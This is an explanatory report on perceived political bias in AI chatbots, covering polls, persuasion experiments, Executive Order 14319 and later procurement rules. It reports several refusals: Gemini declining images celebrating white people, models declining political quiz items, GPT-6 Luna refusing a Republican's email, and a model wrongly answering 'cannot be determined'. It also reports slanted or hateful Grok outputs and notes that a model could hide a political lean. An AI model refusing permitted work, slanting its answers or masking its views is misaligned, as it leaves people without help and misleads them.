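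Other evidence fits this explanation badly. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure about it. When asked to choose, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but more of them thought Trump prioritised innovation than thought he prioritised safety. If Republicans were simply copying Trump's opinions, they would presumably know what those opinions were and share them.

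The change of administration better explains the answers about government. After a Republican took office, Republicans became more confident in federal regulation and Democrats much less so, as one would expect if people trust the government more when their own party runs it. These shifts are weak evidence about attitudes toward chatbots.

John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, thinks voters now see the companies themselves differently. He told Axios that the public had seen big technology firms as left-leaning for a decade, but that AI firms, "with the exception of Anthropic", had "all shifted to the right". The administration also attacked Anthropic more openly than any other AI company, so Anthropic's tiny gap fits his account. But the ranking had never included Anthropic before, so nobody can tell whether the dispute with the Pentagon cost it Republican support. Democrats have their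 own reasons to think the industry has moved right. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention the political donations of AI companies and their executives, and a "QuitGPT" campaign among left-wing organisers.

Axios also points to younger voters, who lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs, but its figures support this explanation only weakly. Among Gen Z, 42% expected AI to harm job prospects and wages for people like them, compared with 39% of Gen X and 37% of baby boomers. The parties' age make-up also changes too slowly to open a 12-point gap in two years. Worry about work could still explain part of the difference between the parties at any one time, since 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Annenberg they feared losing their job or hours to AI.

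Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Republicans who like AI are thinking about something other than politics. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, while only 13% of adults get news from them. An accountant who thinks ChatGPT leans left may still like using it for spreadsheets. OpenAI has a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, even though Republicans were more likely to tell DiGiuseppe and Robison that ChatGPT was biased against them.

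This can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans are no more distrustful than Democrats even when the question is about political information. Either few Republicans have heard or believed the charge of bias, or it has lowered trust that would otherwise be higher. Polls can't distinguish these possibilities because they lack a comparable group of Republicans who never heard the charge, which an experiment can create.

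### A warning before a conversation

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. They first asked people about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They chose claims that would not all suit one party. Of the 2,414 people in the first pool, 93% believed at least one of the claims.

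Each participant then discussed one of their own mistaken beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an older model, and instructed it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each person to see one of four screens:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems draw on diverse sources, that companies try to reduce bias, and that no system is perfectly neutral. This message named no political direction.
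- A third group read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of material that favoured the other party. Republicans read about mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, while Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites.
- The fourth group read a similar message with added details about Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

The added details were true in both versions. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and they saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticised their party, and they saw him at the White House with Trump. True facts about the same man supported opposite conclusions about the same chatbot, so judging a company by one fact about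 its chief executive can mislead.

The table shows how far people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General warning | About the same as with no message | No clear loss |
| Bias against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same kind of message, plus Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

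The message about Altman therefore reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. It reduced complete changes of mind even more. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. The details about Altman may have added little, since the two partisan warnings had similar effects.

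Warning people that ChatGPT was biased made them harder to persuade, but even after the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect.

The general warning also told people not to treat the chatbot as a final authority, but it had no effect. This suggests that people discounted ChatGPT because they thought it favored the other side, and not just because they had read that AI can be biased. However, the warning also included reassurance about the companies' efforts, which might have offset the caution.

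People stayed engaged after reading the partisan warnings. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and choose which person argued more and which was more dismissive. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, and were not clearly more dismissive. This looks like people defending their side against an opponent. But the participants were being paid to complete three rounds. Outside a survey, someone who thinks a chatbot is biased can stop using it or never start.

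The strongest warning of bias made people less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). It reduced their trust in AI chatbots for reliable information by 0.10 standard deviations. It also made them less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy.

The researchers found no clear difference between the parties in the loss of persuasion. It was larger among Democrats, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The researchers had worried that Republicans, who had already heard a lot about "woke AI", would react differently. Republicans in the control group were more likely to see a bias against their party, but the warnings raised that suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically clear. Strong partisans also did not react clearly more than weak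 ones.

The effect also persisted whether or not the participant's mistaken belief matched their party's line. With a Republican who supported rent control, ChatGPT argued against it, a position conservatives usually hold, yet the warning described ChatGPT as biased towards progressives. If such participants still resisted the argument, they were probably reacting more to ChatGPT's reputation than to the argument's politics.

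Whether this resistance is good depends on whether the chatbot is right. In this experiment, it left more people believing things that most economists think are false. If a chatbot were spreading falsehoods, the same suspicion could protect its users. The warning gave participants no way to tell these cases apart, because it was about ChatGPT in general and did not identify an error in anything ChatGPT told them.

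### Chatbots that seem to share the user's politics

People might too readily trust a chatbot that seems to agree with them. Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, tested this in three experiments with 513 participants in total. People who thought AI-generated text or images matched their own politics were more willing to accept and rely on the AI. They also took the match as a sign that the AI was objective, the reverse of the hostile media effect.

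Participants who thought the AI shared their political views also trusted it more with tasks that didn't involve a political opinion. They were more likely to let it use sensitive functions of their smartphones and to support its use in approving loans or moderating social media. If perceived disagreement reduces trust in the same way, a Republican who decides from a screenshot that Claude is progressive might become reluctant to let it work on a home security system, even if it writes excellent code. But participants judged the agreement themselves, and those who already liked AI may have been more inclined to think it agreed with them, so their trust could partly explain the perceived agreement.

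He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave people a choice between two chatbots that used GPT-5.1 to check news headlines. One could search only left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was set up the same way for the right. Participants saw a list of outlets for each bot, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but were not told that the bots had political instructions.

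Of the 293 people who could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives therefore chose a fact-checker that relied on left-leaning outlets. A company that launches a conservative chatbot can't assume that all conservatives will want it, at least for checking facts.

The choice modestly reduced accuracy. Across this study and an earlier one, in which 412 people used both bots, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80–86%. The ranges were closer for false headlines, at 90–91% for the left-leaning bot and 85–91% for the right-leaning one. These figures reflect the outlets each bot could search, so they don't show that every right-leaning chatbot would be less accurate. Both bots also had to consult fact-checking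 sites such as Snopes where possible.

The participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using a bot. The table shows the average change.

| Headline and the bot's verdict | Earlier study, using both bots | Later study, using the chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
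| False headline, labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the bot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. A mistaken verdict on a true headline reduced the accuracy of people's judgments about as much as a correct one improved it, although mistakes were much less common. Both bots usually made people's judgments more accurate because both were usually right.

The bot's politics mattered surprisingly little. In the earlier study, a bot's check raised people's trust in a true headline less if the headline came from the other political side and the bot also seemed distant from their own views. He and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines. In a University of Washington experiment, people made political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or ordinary version of ChatGPT. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the slant of whichever biased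 version they used.

These results seem to conflict with the 28% loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured, but their participants read an explicit accusation just before the conversation, while users of the fact-checking bots had to infer the slant from a list of outlets and the bots' answers. The topics also differed. The bots gave sourced verdicts on headlines, which are usually true or false, whereas a belief about trade or taxes may be part of someone's politics. If the accusation explains the difference, a fairly neutral chatbot that has been accused of bias could persuade fewer people than a slanted one that hasn't. No one has tested two such chatbots side by side.

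### From a warning to a viral example

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings resemble what people post about chatbots, but they were general claims about training data, which a reader would struggle to check, and in one version about a chief executive. A viral screenshot shows particular words, and it could do more harm than a general warning because it is vivid, or less because a sceptical reader can dismiss it as a single mistake. The warnings also came from academic researchers, while most viral examples come from partisans, whose opponents may not believe them.

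The experiment was also short. Participants answered the final questions right after the conversation, and the researchers then told them that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive. Nobody knows whether the suspicion would have lasted a week, or whether hearing the same charge every month would strengthen it or make people tire of the charge. Daily use might weaken the suspicion, since someone who has had many useful conversations with ChatGPT can weigh them against a warning. Changing the answers themselves may also help. Harrison reported that telling models to be neutral made Republicans modestly more interested in using them.

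The effect on trust doesn't show up in polls, perhaps partly because it is small. The strongest warning lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move about four people in 100 from trusting to distrusting if opinion is divided fairly evenly. If half of all Republicans had heard a similar charge and reacted the same way, the share of Republicans who trust chatbots would be about two percentage points lower. The Center Square's poll included 915 Republicans, so its margin of error for them was at least three points. A two-point drop would be too small to detect in that poll, and even harder to see in a comparison of the parties if Democrats had also grown suspicious for their own reasons.

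## How examples became government rules

Viral examples have changed the terms on which the US government buys AI, though they may have changed public opinion too little for polls to detect. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order justifies this rule with three examples of what AI models had done and cites no audit, poll or study.

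### Where the three examples came from

The order gives no names, dates or sources for its examples:

- "One major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images.
- "Another AI model" refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.
- An AI model asserted that a user should not "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

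This wording suggests that more than one model was involved, but all three descriptions closely match what Google's Gemini did in February 2024, 17 months before Trump signed the order.

Gemini's images of historical figures became famous through a post on X by the account End of Wokeness. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), the post appeared to show Gemini answering a request for a portrait of a Founding Father with four men in colonial dress, none of them white. Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the criticism. Google, which later admitted that its tuning for diversity had misfired, stopped Gemini from making images of people. A week later, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) found the same kind of mistakes in Meta's image tool.

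The refusal to celebrate white people most likely comes from a test by Fox News Digital. In Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, reporters asked Gemini for images celebrating the "diversity and achievements" of several groups. Gemini agreed for Native Americans and Asians, and white people appeared to be the only group it refused. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Jack Krawczyk, a Google product director, told Fox there was "an apparent oversight that we are addressing". Google then blocked images of people, so Gemini refused every group. The order's phrase "another AI model" could be a mistake or a reference to a different product. Fox later tested four chatbots, and Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* reported evidence of racial bias in all of them.

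The New American, a conservative magazine, traces the nuclear question to a 24 February 2024 post by an X user called The Rabbit Hole, who asked Gemini about misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former Olympic athlete. Gemini began with a flat no. It then called the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer", according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). The order included only the no, though a person reading the whole answer might have found it more muddled than dogmatic.

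Musk called the answer staggering and predicted that Google would make the problem less obvious. The next day, technology expert Robert Graham posted a nearly identical answer from Musk's own chatbot, Grok, although other users got more nuanced ones, the Daily Dot reported. There seems to be no record of Google fixing Gemini's answer about Jenner, but Futurism found that Gemini had reversed its answer to a similar question, about whether someone could use a racial slur to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

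The table applies the four steps from one example to an industry.

| Example | Did it happen? | Was it usual? | Did the company intend it? | Did other companies' models do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered historical figures | Yes, Google admitted it | Common enough for many users to find within three weeks | Google wanted diverse images, but almost certainly not these | Meta's did |
| Refusal to celebrate white people | Yes, if the model was Gemini | Apparently, since Fox and many users saw it | Google called it an oversight | Unclear |
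| Nuclear apocalypse answer | Yes, but with a hedge that the order omits | Unknown | Unknown | Grok's did at least once |

Grok's answer is evidence against the idea that Google planned Gemini's answer, because Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots and surely didn't order the same reply. But it also suggests that the problem extended beyond Google. If Trump's staff had known about Grok's answer, they could have used it to argue that even a company trying to avoid progressive habits may pick them up.

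The order's three examples are enough to support its mildest claim, that ideology built into a model "can distort" its output, but they can't show that DEI is among the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, as the order also claims. The White House could have cited better evidence of a widespread lean. Two months earlier, Westwood and colleagues had published a study of 24 models that measured a left slant, though it did not show that any company intended the slant.

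### What the order requires

When a user wants facts or analysis, the truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not skew their answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

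The word "intentionally" greatly narrows that ban. A company whose model picked up a left lean from training on Reddit has not clearly broken it, so the ban might allow most of the lean that audits find. To prove a breach, an agency would need to know what the developer intended, which a model's outputs rarely reveal.

Vendors can also satisfy the order's neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments, for instance by publishing the system prompt. Read literally, this could allow Gab to sell the government its conservative chatbot, Arya, if it disclosed the instructions that make Arya conservative. A progressive company could do the same. But the same principle requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools," which suggests that such chatbots wouldn't qualify, and the order doesn't resolve the conflict.

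Each new contract must require the model to follow the principles. If a vendor breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end it and charge the vendor for removing the system. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. It does not apply to the private market, and it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private models work.

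Two of the three examples were images, but the order's rules apply to models that write text, so a model could follow all of them and still generate an image of a Black Viking. The White House left its budget office to decide how far the principles should apply beyond text.

### Measurement is optional

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. It extends the documentation requirements to image tools "where practicable" and omits the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

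Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the system, such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A model card may contain a bias score, but the memo doesn't require one.

An agency that wants more may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo suggests paired prompts on political topics as one method. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. These requests are optional, and the memo sets no standard test or passing score. OpenAI could submit its estimate that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show political bias, and Anthropic could submit its 98.3% score for even-handedness, but a buyer could not compare the two numbers because they measure different things.

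By contrast, every agency must have a process for staff to report single outputs that violate the rules, but nobody has to count the answers that caused no complaint. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than three million users. If each asked one political question, a fair chatbot that gave a one-sided answer once in 100,000 tries would still produce about 30 of them. Staff could report all 30 accurately and leave their superiors with the false impression that the chatbot is biased.

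The memo protects vendors from losing a contract over one bad answer. It reserves termination for a vendor that "refuses to take corrective action", so a complaint should normally lead to a repair. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes a supporter who found the memo "refreshing" and welcomed contracts based on metrics. The memo allows such contracts, but agencies can also comply without measuring political bias.

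Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that vendors will be evaluating their own systems. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she also points out that user feedback often reaches only the vendor, which then decides whether to act. She recommends independent evaluations and public reports of problems. Public reports would let other users check a complaint, but would also regularly supply new viral examples.

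### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The Energy Department came closest to requiring measurement. Its 8 May letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a standard clause that says a system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for systematic bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If the government finds "material instances of systematic bias", a standard that one odd answer would rarely meet, the contractor must fix them for free.

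The department's clause is also stricter than the order in one way, because it covers a model that systematically favours a party without anyone intending it. Judging by the audits, many current models might fail, but the clause sets no limit on how large a lean is acceptable. It also protects "any" viewpoint. If someone asks an Energy Department chatbot whether human activity is warming the planet, an accurate answer puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage, so the department will have to decide which of its rules comes first.

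The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, tried several versions. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored DEI as the named example of a dogma. It also banned intentional partisan judgments without the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. Taken literally, this ban might have stopped a model from drafting a partisan speech on request. Another provision would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. FedScoop's *GSA looks to follow DOD’s lead with new AI clause* linked that provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

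Under the same draft, the government could test systems at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. The law firm Baker Botts objected in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft set no standard for telling such content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tests its model for demographic bias, as some state laws increasingly require, the government might treat those tests as ideology. Secrecy has a purpose, because companies can train a model to do well on a test they have seen. But a vendor that fails a hidden test has no way to check whether the questions were fair.

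A revised draft of GSA's AI clause in June drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that many contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" because they resell or build on models that other companies control. Palantir, which supplies data software to the government, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything another firm's model does, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). EPIC (2026) reported that civil liberties groups asked GSA to drop the principles, calling them "ill-defined".

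GSA largely backed down in late September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause omits the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. That requirement no longer includes the word "historical", which had tied the principle to the Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

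| Rule | What it forbids or asks for | How the government would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI", no hidden partisan judgments | Left to later guidance |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Vendors' documents, users' reports and, if an agency wants them, vendors' test results |
| GSA's first draft, early 2026 | No manipulation, with DEI named again, and no intentional partisan judgments at all | The government's own undisclosed tests |
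| Energy Department, May 2026 | No systematic favouring of any party or viewpoint by default | Contractors' tests, with yearly checks |
| GSA's final clause, autumn 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | Government tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah". She told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But GSA can't repeal the order, and contractors must still hand over documents about the principles on request. The government may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem.

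The financial threat is smaller than the executive order implied. GSA capped a contractor's payment for removing a system at 25% of the value of the affected order. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, according to Hickok. If the cap applied to that deal, xAI would owe each agency at most about ten cents. Losing access to the government, or a public finding of bias, would cost a company much more.

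The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates and contract language that its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory under the Pentagon's memo. Flexible templates are practical for an organisation that buys AI for uses as different as payroll and logistics, but they could lead two offices to ask the same vendor for quite different evidence of neutrality.

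### Complaints about single answers

A member of Congress can act on one answer without writing a rule. When Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon about Alexa's praise for Kamala Harris, the company had already blocked the answers, and it later apologised and blamed a gap in its list of fixed replies. One well-documented answer was enough reason to ask what had happened, and Amazon had the records to explain it. A law based on the assumption that Amazon favoured Harris would have treated an oversight as political bias.

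Complaints about Grok had a different outcome. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that buying or using Grok violated the order, citing Grok's posts about "white genocide" and others that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. These were also viral examples, and xAI had corrected some of the behaviour, as Google had with Gemini. But in the "white genocide" case somebody had changed the system prompt to produce a political answer, so there was better evidence of intent than for any example in the order.

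Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that Grok had faced none, and that the administration kept expanding its use. An official could reasonably answer that the old incidents don't show how the government's current version of Grok behaves, but the same answer applies equally to Gemini's images from 2024.

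### Is the order a fair response?

The best defence of the government's rules is that it is a customer. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, told FedScoop in August 2025 that the agency wanted models that prioritise "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", which few buyers would object to. A customer also needs less proof than a critic does. If the National Park Service wants pictures of the Constitutional Convention and has seen one model get the delegates' race wrong, it can demand accuracy from every supplier without proving that the error is common or deliberate. The examples were real, Google had admitted the most famous one, and companies can still sell other customers whatever they like.

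This defence supports the truth-seeking principle better than it supports the order's account of who is to blame. All three examples are of progressive slant. Grok's posts praising Hitler appeared 15 days before Trump signed the order, which doesn't mention them. Adding Grok would have strengthened the case for neutral AI by showing that the danger comes from both directions, but it would also have undercut the claim that DEI is the main problem. The ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" is at least worded evenly, and a later administration could use it against a conservative chatbot.

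Vagueness is a more practical problem. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a housing official asks a chatbot why Black Americans are less likely to own homes, an accurate summary of the research would include discrimination in lending, which many scholars discuss as part of systemic racism. The truth-seeking principle seems to require that material, but a hostile reader could cite the definition of DEI to object to it. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly told Will that "ideological content" in GSA's clause could mean "very different things to different people".

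McSherry also worried that the phrase could become code for refusing to work with a company because of content officials dislike. The government has wide freedom to choose products, but a vendor that can't tell what will count as ideology has a reason to avoid anything the current administration might object to. Since companies often sell the same underlying models to the public, that caution could affect people who never use a government chatbot.

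Many Democrats fear that the order will push AI to the right in the name of neutrality. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Will that even GSA's milder clause could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with a political agenda, though he thought it left less room for "political weaponization" than the earlier drafts. The refusals on America.gov raised the same fear among Trump's critics, because the administration controlled a chatbot that was contradicting the president. Nobody has shown that the administration ordered those refusals.

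So far there is little sign of a general shift to the right. Brookings found that chatbots other than Grok had changed little as power changed hands in Washington, and the 2026 audits still mostly found a left lean. But people fear what officials could do with hidden tests and undefined terms, and these results can't rule that out. Agencies could better address that fear by running the same paired prompts on Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and publishing every result, including those that embarrass the administration's favourite suppliers.

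## How perceptions of bias constrain what companies build

Procurement rules apply only to what companies sell to the government, but fear of looking biased may affect every version of a chatbot. The argument that it does has four parts:

1. AI companies need users and contracts from both parties.
2. Partisans judge a chatbot by its most memorable answers.
3. On some questions, no answer looks fair to both sides.
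4. Companies therefore choose their chatbots' behaviour partly for how it will look.

If companies make their AI systems cautious about politics to avoid seeming biased, a user who gets a cautious answer can't tell whether it is cautious for that reason or because the evidence is unclear.

### How well the argument holds up

Large AI companies want customers from both parties. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it wants Claude to be "seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". A company that pleases only the party in power also risks losing its federal contracts after the next election. A company that hopes to sell to most offices in the country can't aim at one side the way a small firm like Gab can.

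Few chatbot conversations are about politics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 conversations from one week, about 5.75% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.51% were about elections or voting. On Election Day these shares rose to about 10% and more than 5%, respectively, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A company therefore earns little from political answers, but a bad one could drive away a customer who came for help with code, so the company has a reason to be more cautious than its politically minded users would like.

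The claim that partisans judge by memorable answers has less direct support. Experiments with news stories show that vivid cases influence people more than statistics do, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a chatbot's political answer. Even an explicit warning of bias lowered trust in chatbots only slightly. Companies may act on the claim anyway, because senators and reporters are among those who react to single answers. Amazon blocked Alexa's praise for Kamala Harris within two hours after the video appeared, before anyone could have measured its effect on customers.

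Political questions can usually be answered in a way that looks fair to both sides. When Stray and colleagues tested answers that gave each side a short paragraph, conservatives and liberals approved of them almost equally. Andrew Hall reports a similar result in *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher for quality when readers saw them as unslanted than when they favoured either party.

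The exceptions are questions that demand a verdict. *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO* (Ruiz, 2026), published on the conservative site NewsBusters, criticised Claude for giving no definitive answer to one of these. Claude was asked whether it is "dirtier" for a Democrat to endorse a Republican or for Democrats to recruit a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator, as they had reportedly done in Alaska. Choosing the endorsement would have given NewsBusters a more damaging headline, while choosing the recruitment would have let Democrats accuse Claude of treating a disputed report as fact.

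The best evidence that companies train for appearances is Anthropic's description of its own methods. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of traits, a process it calls character training. One trait is that Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This goal concerns how Claude appears to an observer, so a model could meet it by hiding a political lean as well as by not having one. Other traits concern conduct, such as explaining different perspectives instead of defending only liberal or conservative positions.

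Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic publicised this work while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The timing may explain the publicity, but Anthropic had trained models on such traits since early 2024 and had reported political bias assessments with each new model since February 2025, months before the executive order. Anthropic also argues that a model that pushes one side's views fails to respect the user's independence, a reason that has nothing to do with customers. A company that believed this might build much the same chatbot as one that only feared bad publicity.

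### A question of fact and a question of values

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election. The accurate answer is yes, and courts and recounts found no fraud that would have changed the result. Many Republicans still doubt that he won, so a company that cared only about appearing unbiased might prefer an answer such as "Officials certified Biden's victory, but many Americans continue to question the outcome." That statement is true, but it would lead a reader who knew nothing else to think the result was uncertain.

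Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether some murderers deserve to die, so giving the best case for each side describes the dispute accurately. A confident yes or no would present a moral judgment as a finding. But an answer that simply pairs "it deters murder" with "innocent people have been sentenced to death" would mislead by implying that the two claims are equally well supported. The wrongful convictions are documented, while researchers have not settled whether executions deter anyone. An accurate answer would include both arguments and point out that difference, and some supporters of the death penalty would then see a slant.

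Caution can also reduce accuracy when politics isn't involved. In a standard test of demographic bias, a model reads a short passage about two people, such as one old and one young, and answers a question such as which of them was forgetful. Sometimes the passage doesn't say, and the right answer is "cannot be determined". When the passage did say, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 chose the right person 72.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the drop came from Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined" when the passage made the answer clear. It did so slightly more often when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype, so excess caution also made its errors a little less fair. The cause may have nothing to do with Claude's political training, but a chatbot that learned to avoid committing to answers about politics could fail in the same way.

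### What each way of answering costs

The simplest way to avoid a slanted answer is to refuse the question. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, most eventually answered every question after a reminder or two, but Gemini refused throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Few users would miss a chatbot's opinions on quiz items or its voting recommendations. Only about 0.01% of the US conversations that Anthropic studied included a request for a voting recommendation, but refusing everything political would affect about 575 times as many conversations.

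Anthropic reports that most people who asked Claude about the 2026 election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote when they asked about judicial races or ballot measures, probably because voters have fewer other sources on those contests. A chatbot that refused all these requests would leave voters with less information in the contests where they already have the least.

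Refusals can also be slanted. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a largely AI-run website, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write a Republican's email to a neighbour seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once. A single pair of prompts from a weak source doesn't show a leaning, but any company that lets its chatbot refuse has to check that it refuses both sides equally.

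Giving both sides avoids that problem and does well with readers, but it makes answers longer and creates some false balance. Hall compares it to the Fairness Doctrine, a US rule from 1949 to 1987 that required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy altogether because they feared having to give everyone airtime. A chatbot has unlimited airtime but can overdo the balance. When Gemini failed to say that Hitler had harmed society more than Musk's memes, Hall called it "mealy-mouthed weakness".

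A chatbot that follows expert evidence will sometimes annoy one party more than the other, because that party disputes more of the findings. The company can make this look less partisan by having the chatbot report unwelcome findings to both sides with equal confidence. Someone still has to decide when the evidence is settled, which Hall calls "enormously difficult". He suggests that companies use model cards to record when a system stays neutral, when it states a conclusion and how it handles uncertainty. Users would then at least know which kind of answer they were getting.

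Companies can also adapt answers to the user. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI describes settings that let people adjust ChatGPT's tone or give it standing instructions, and promises that "These controls don't change the facts". Tone and substance are hard to separate in politics, though. Someone who asks for short, direct answers may get ones that leave out the other side's case. Fully adapting answers to each user's politics might please conservatives and progressives in private, but users who compared answers would reasonably conclude that the chatbot tells people what they want to hear.

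Companies could also sell products with openly different politics. Hall cites economic historians who found that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised a connection to a party, so readers knew the politics of what they were buying. The conservative chatbots that Brookings tested did not make this approach look promising. Researchers asked Gab's Arya each of 80 quiz questions three times, and its answers differed on 42.5% of them. It also garbled some answers, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree". When they asked Truth Search about public funding for broadcasters, only one of the articles it cited was about public broadcasting, and another was about the Chinese Communist Party.

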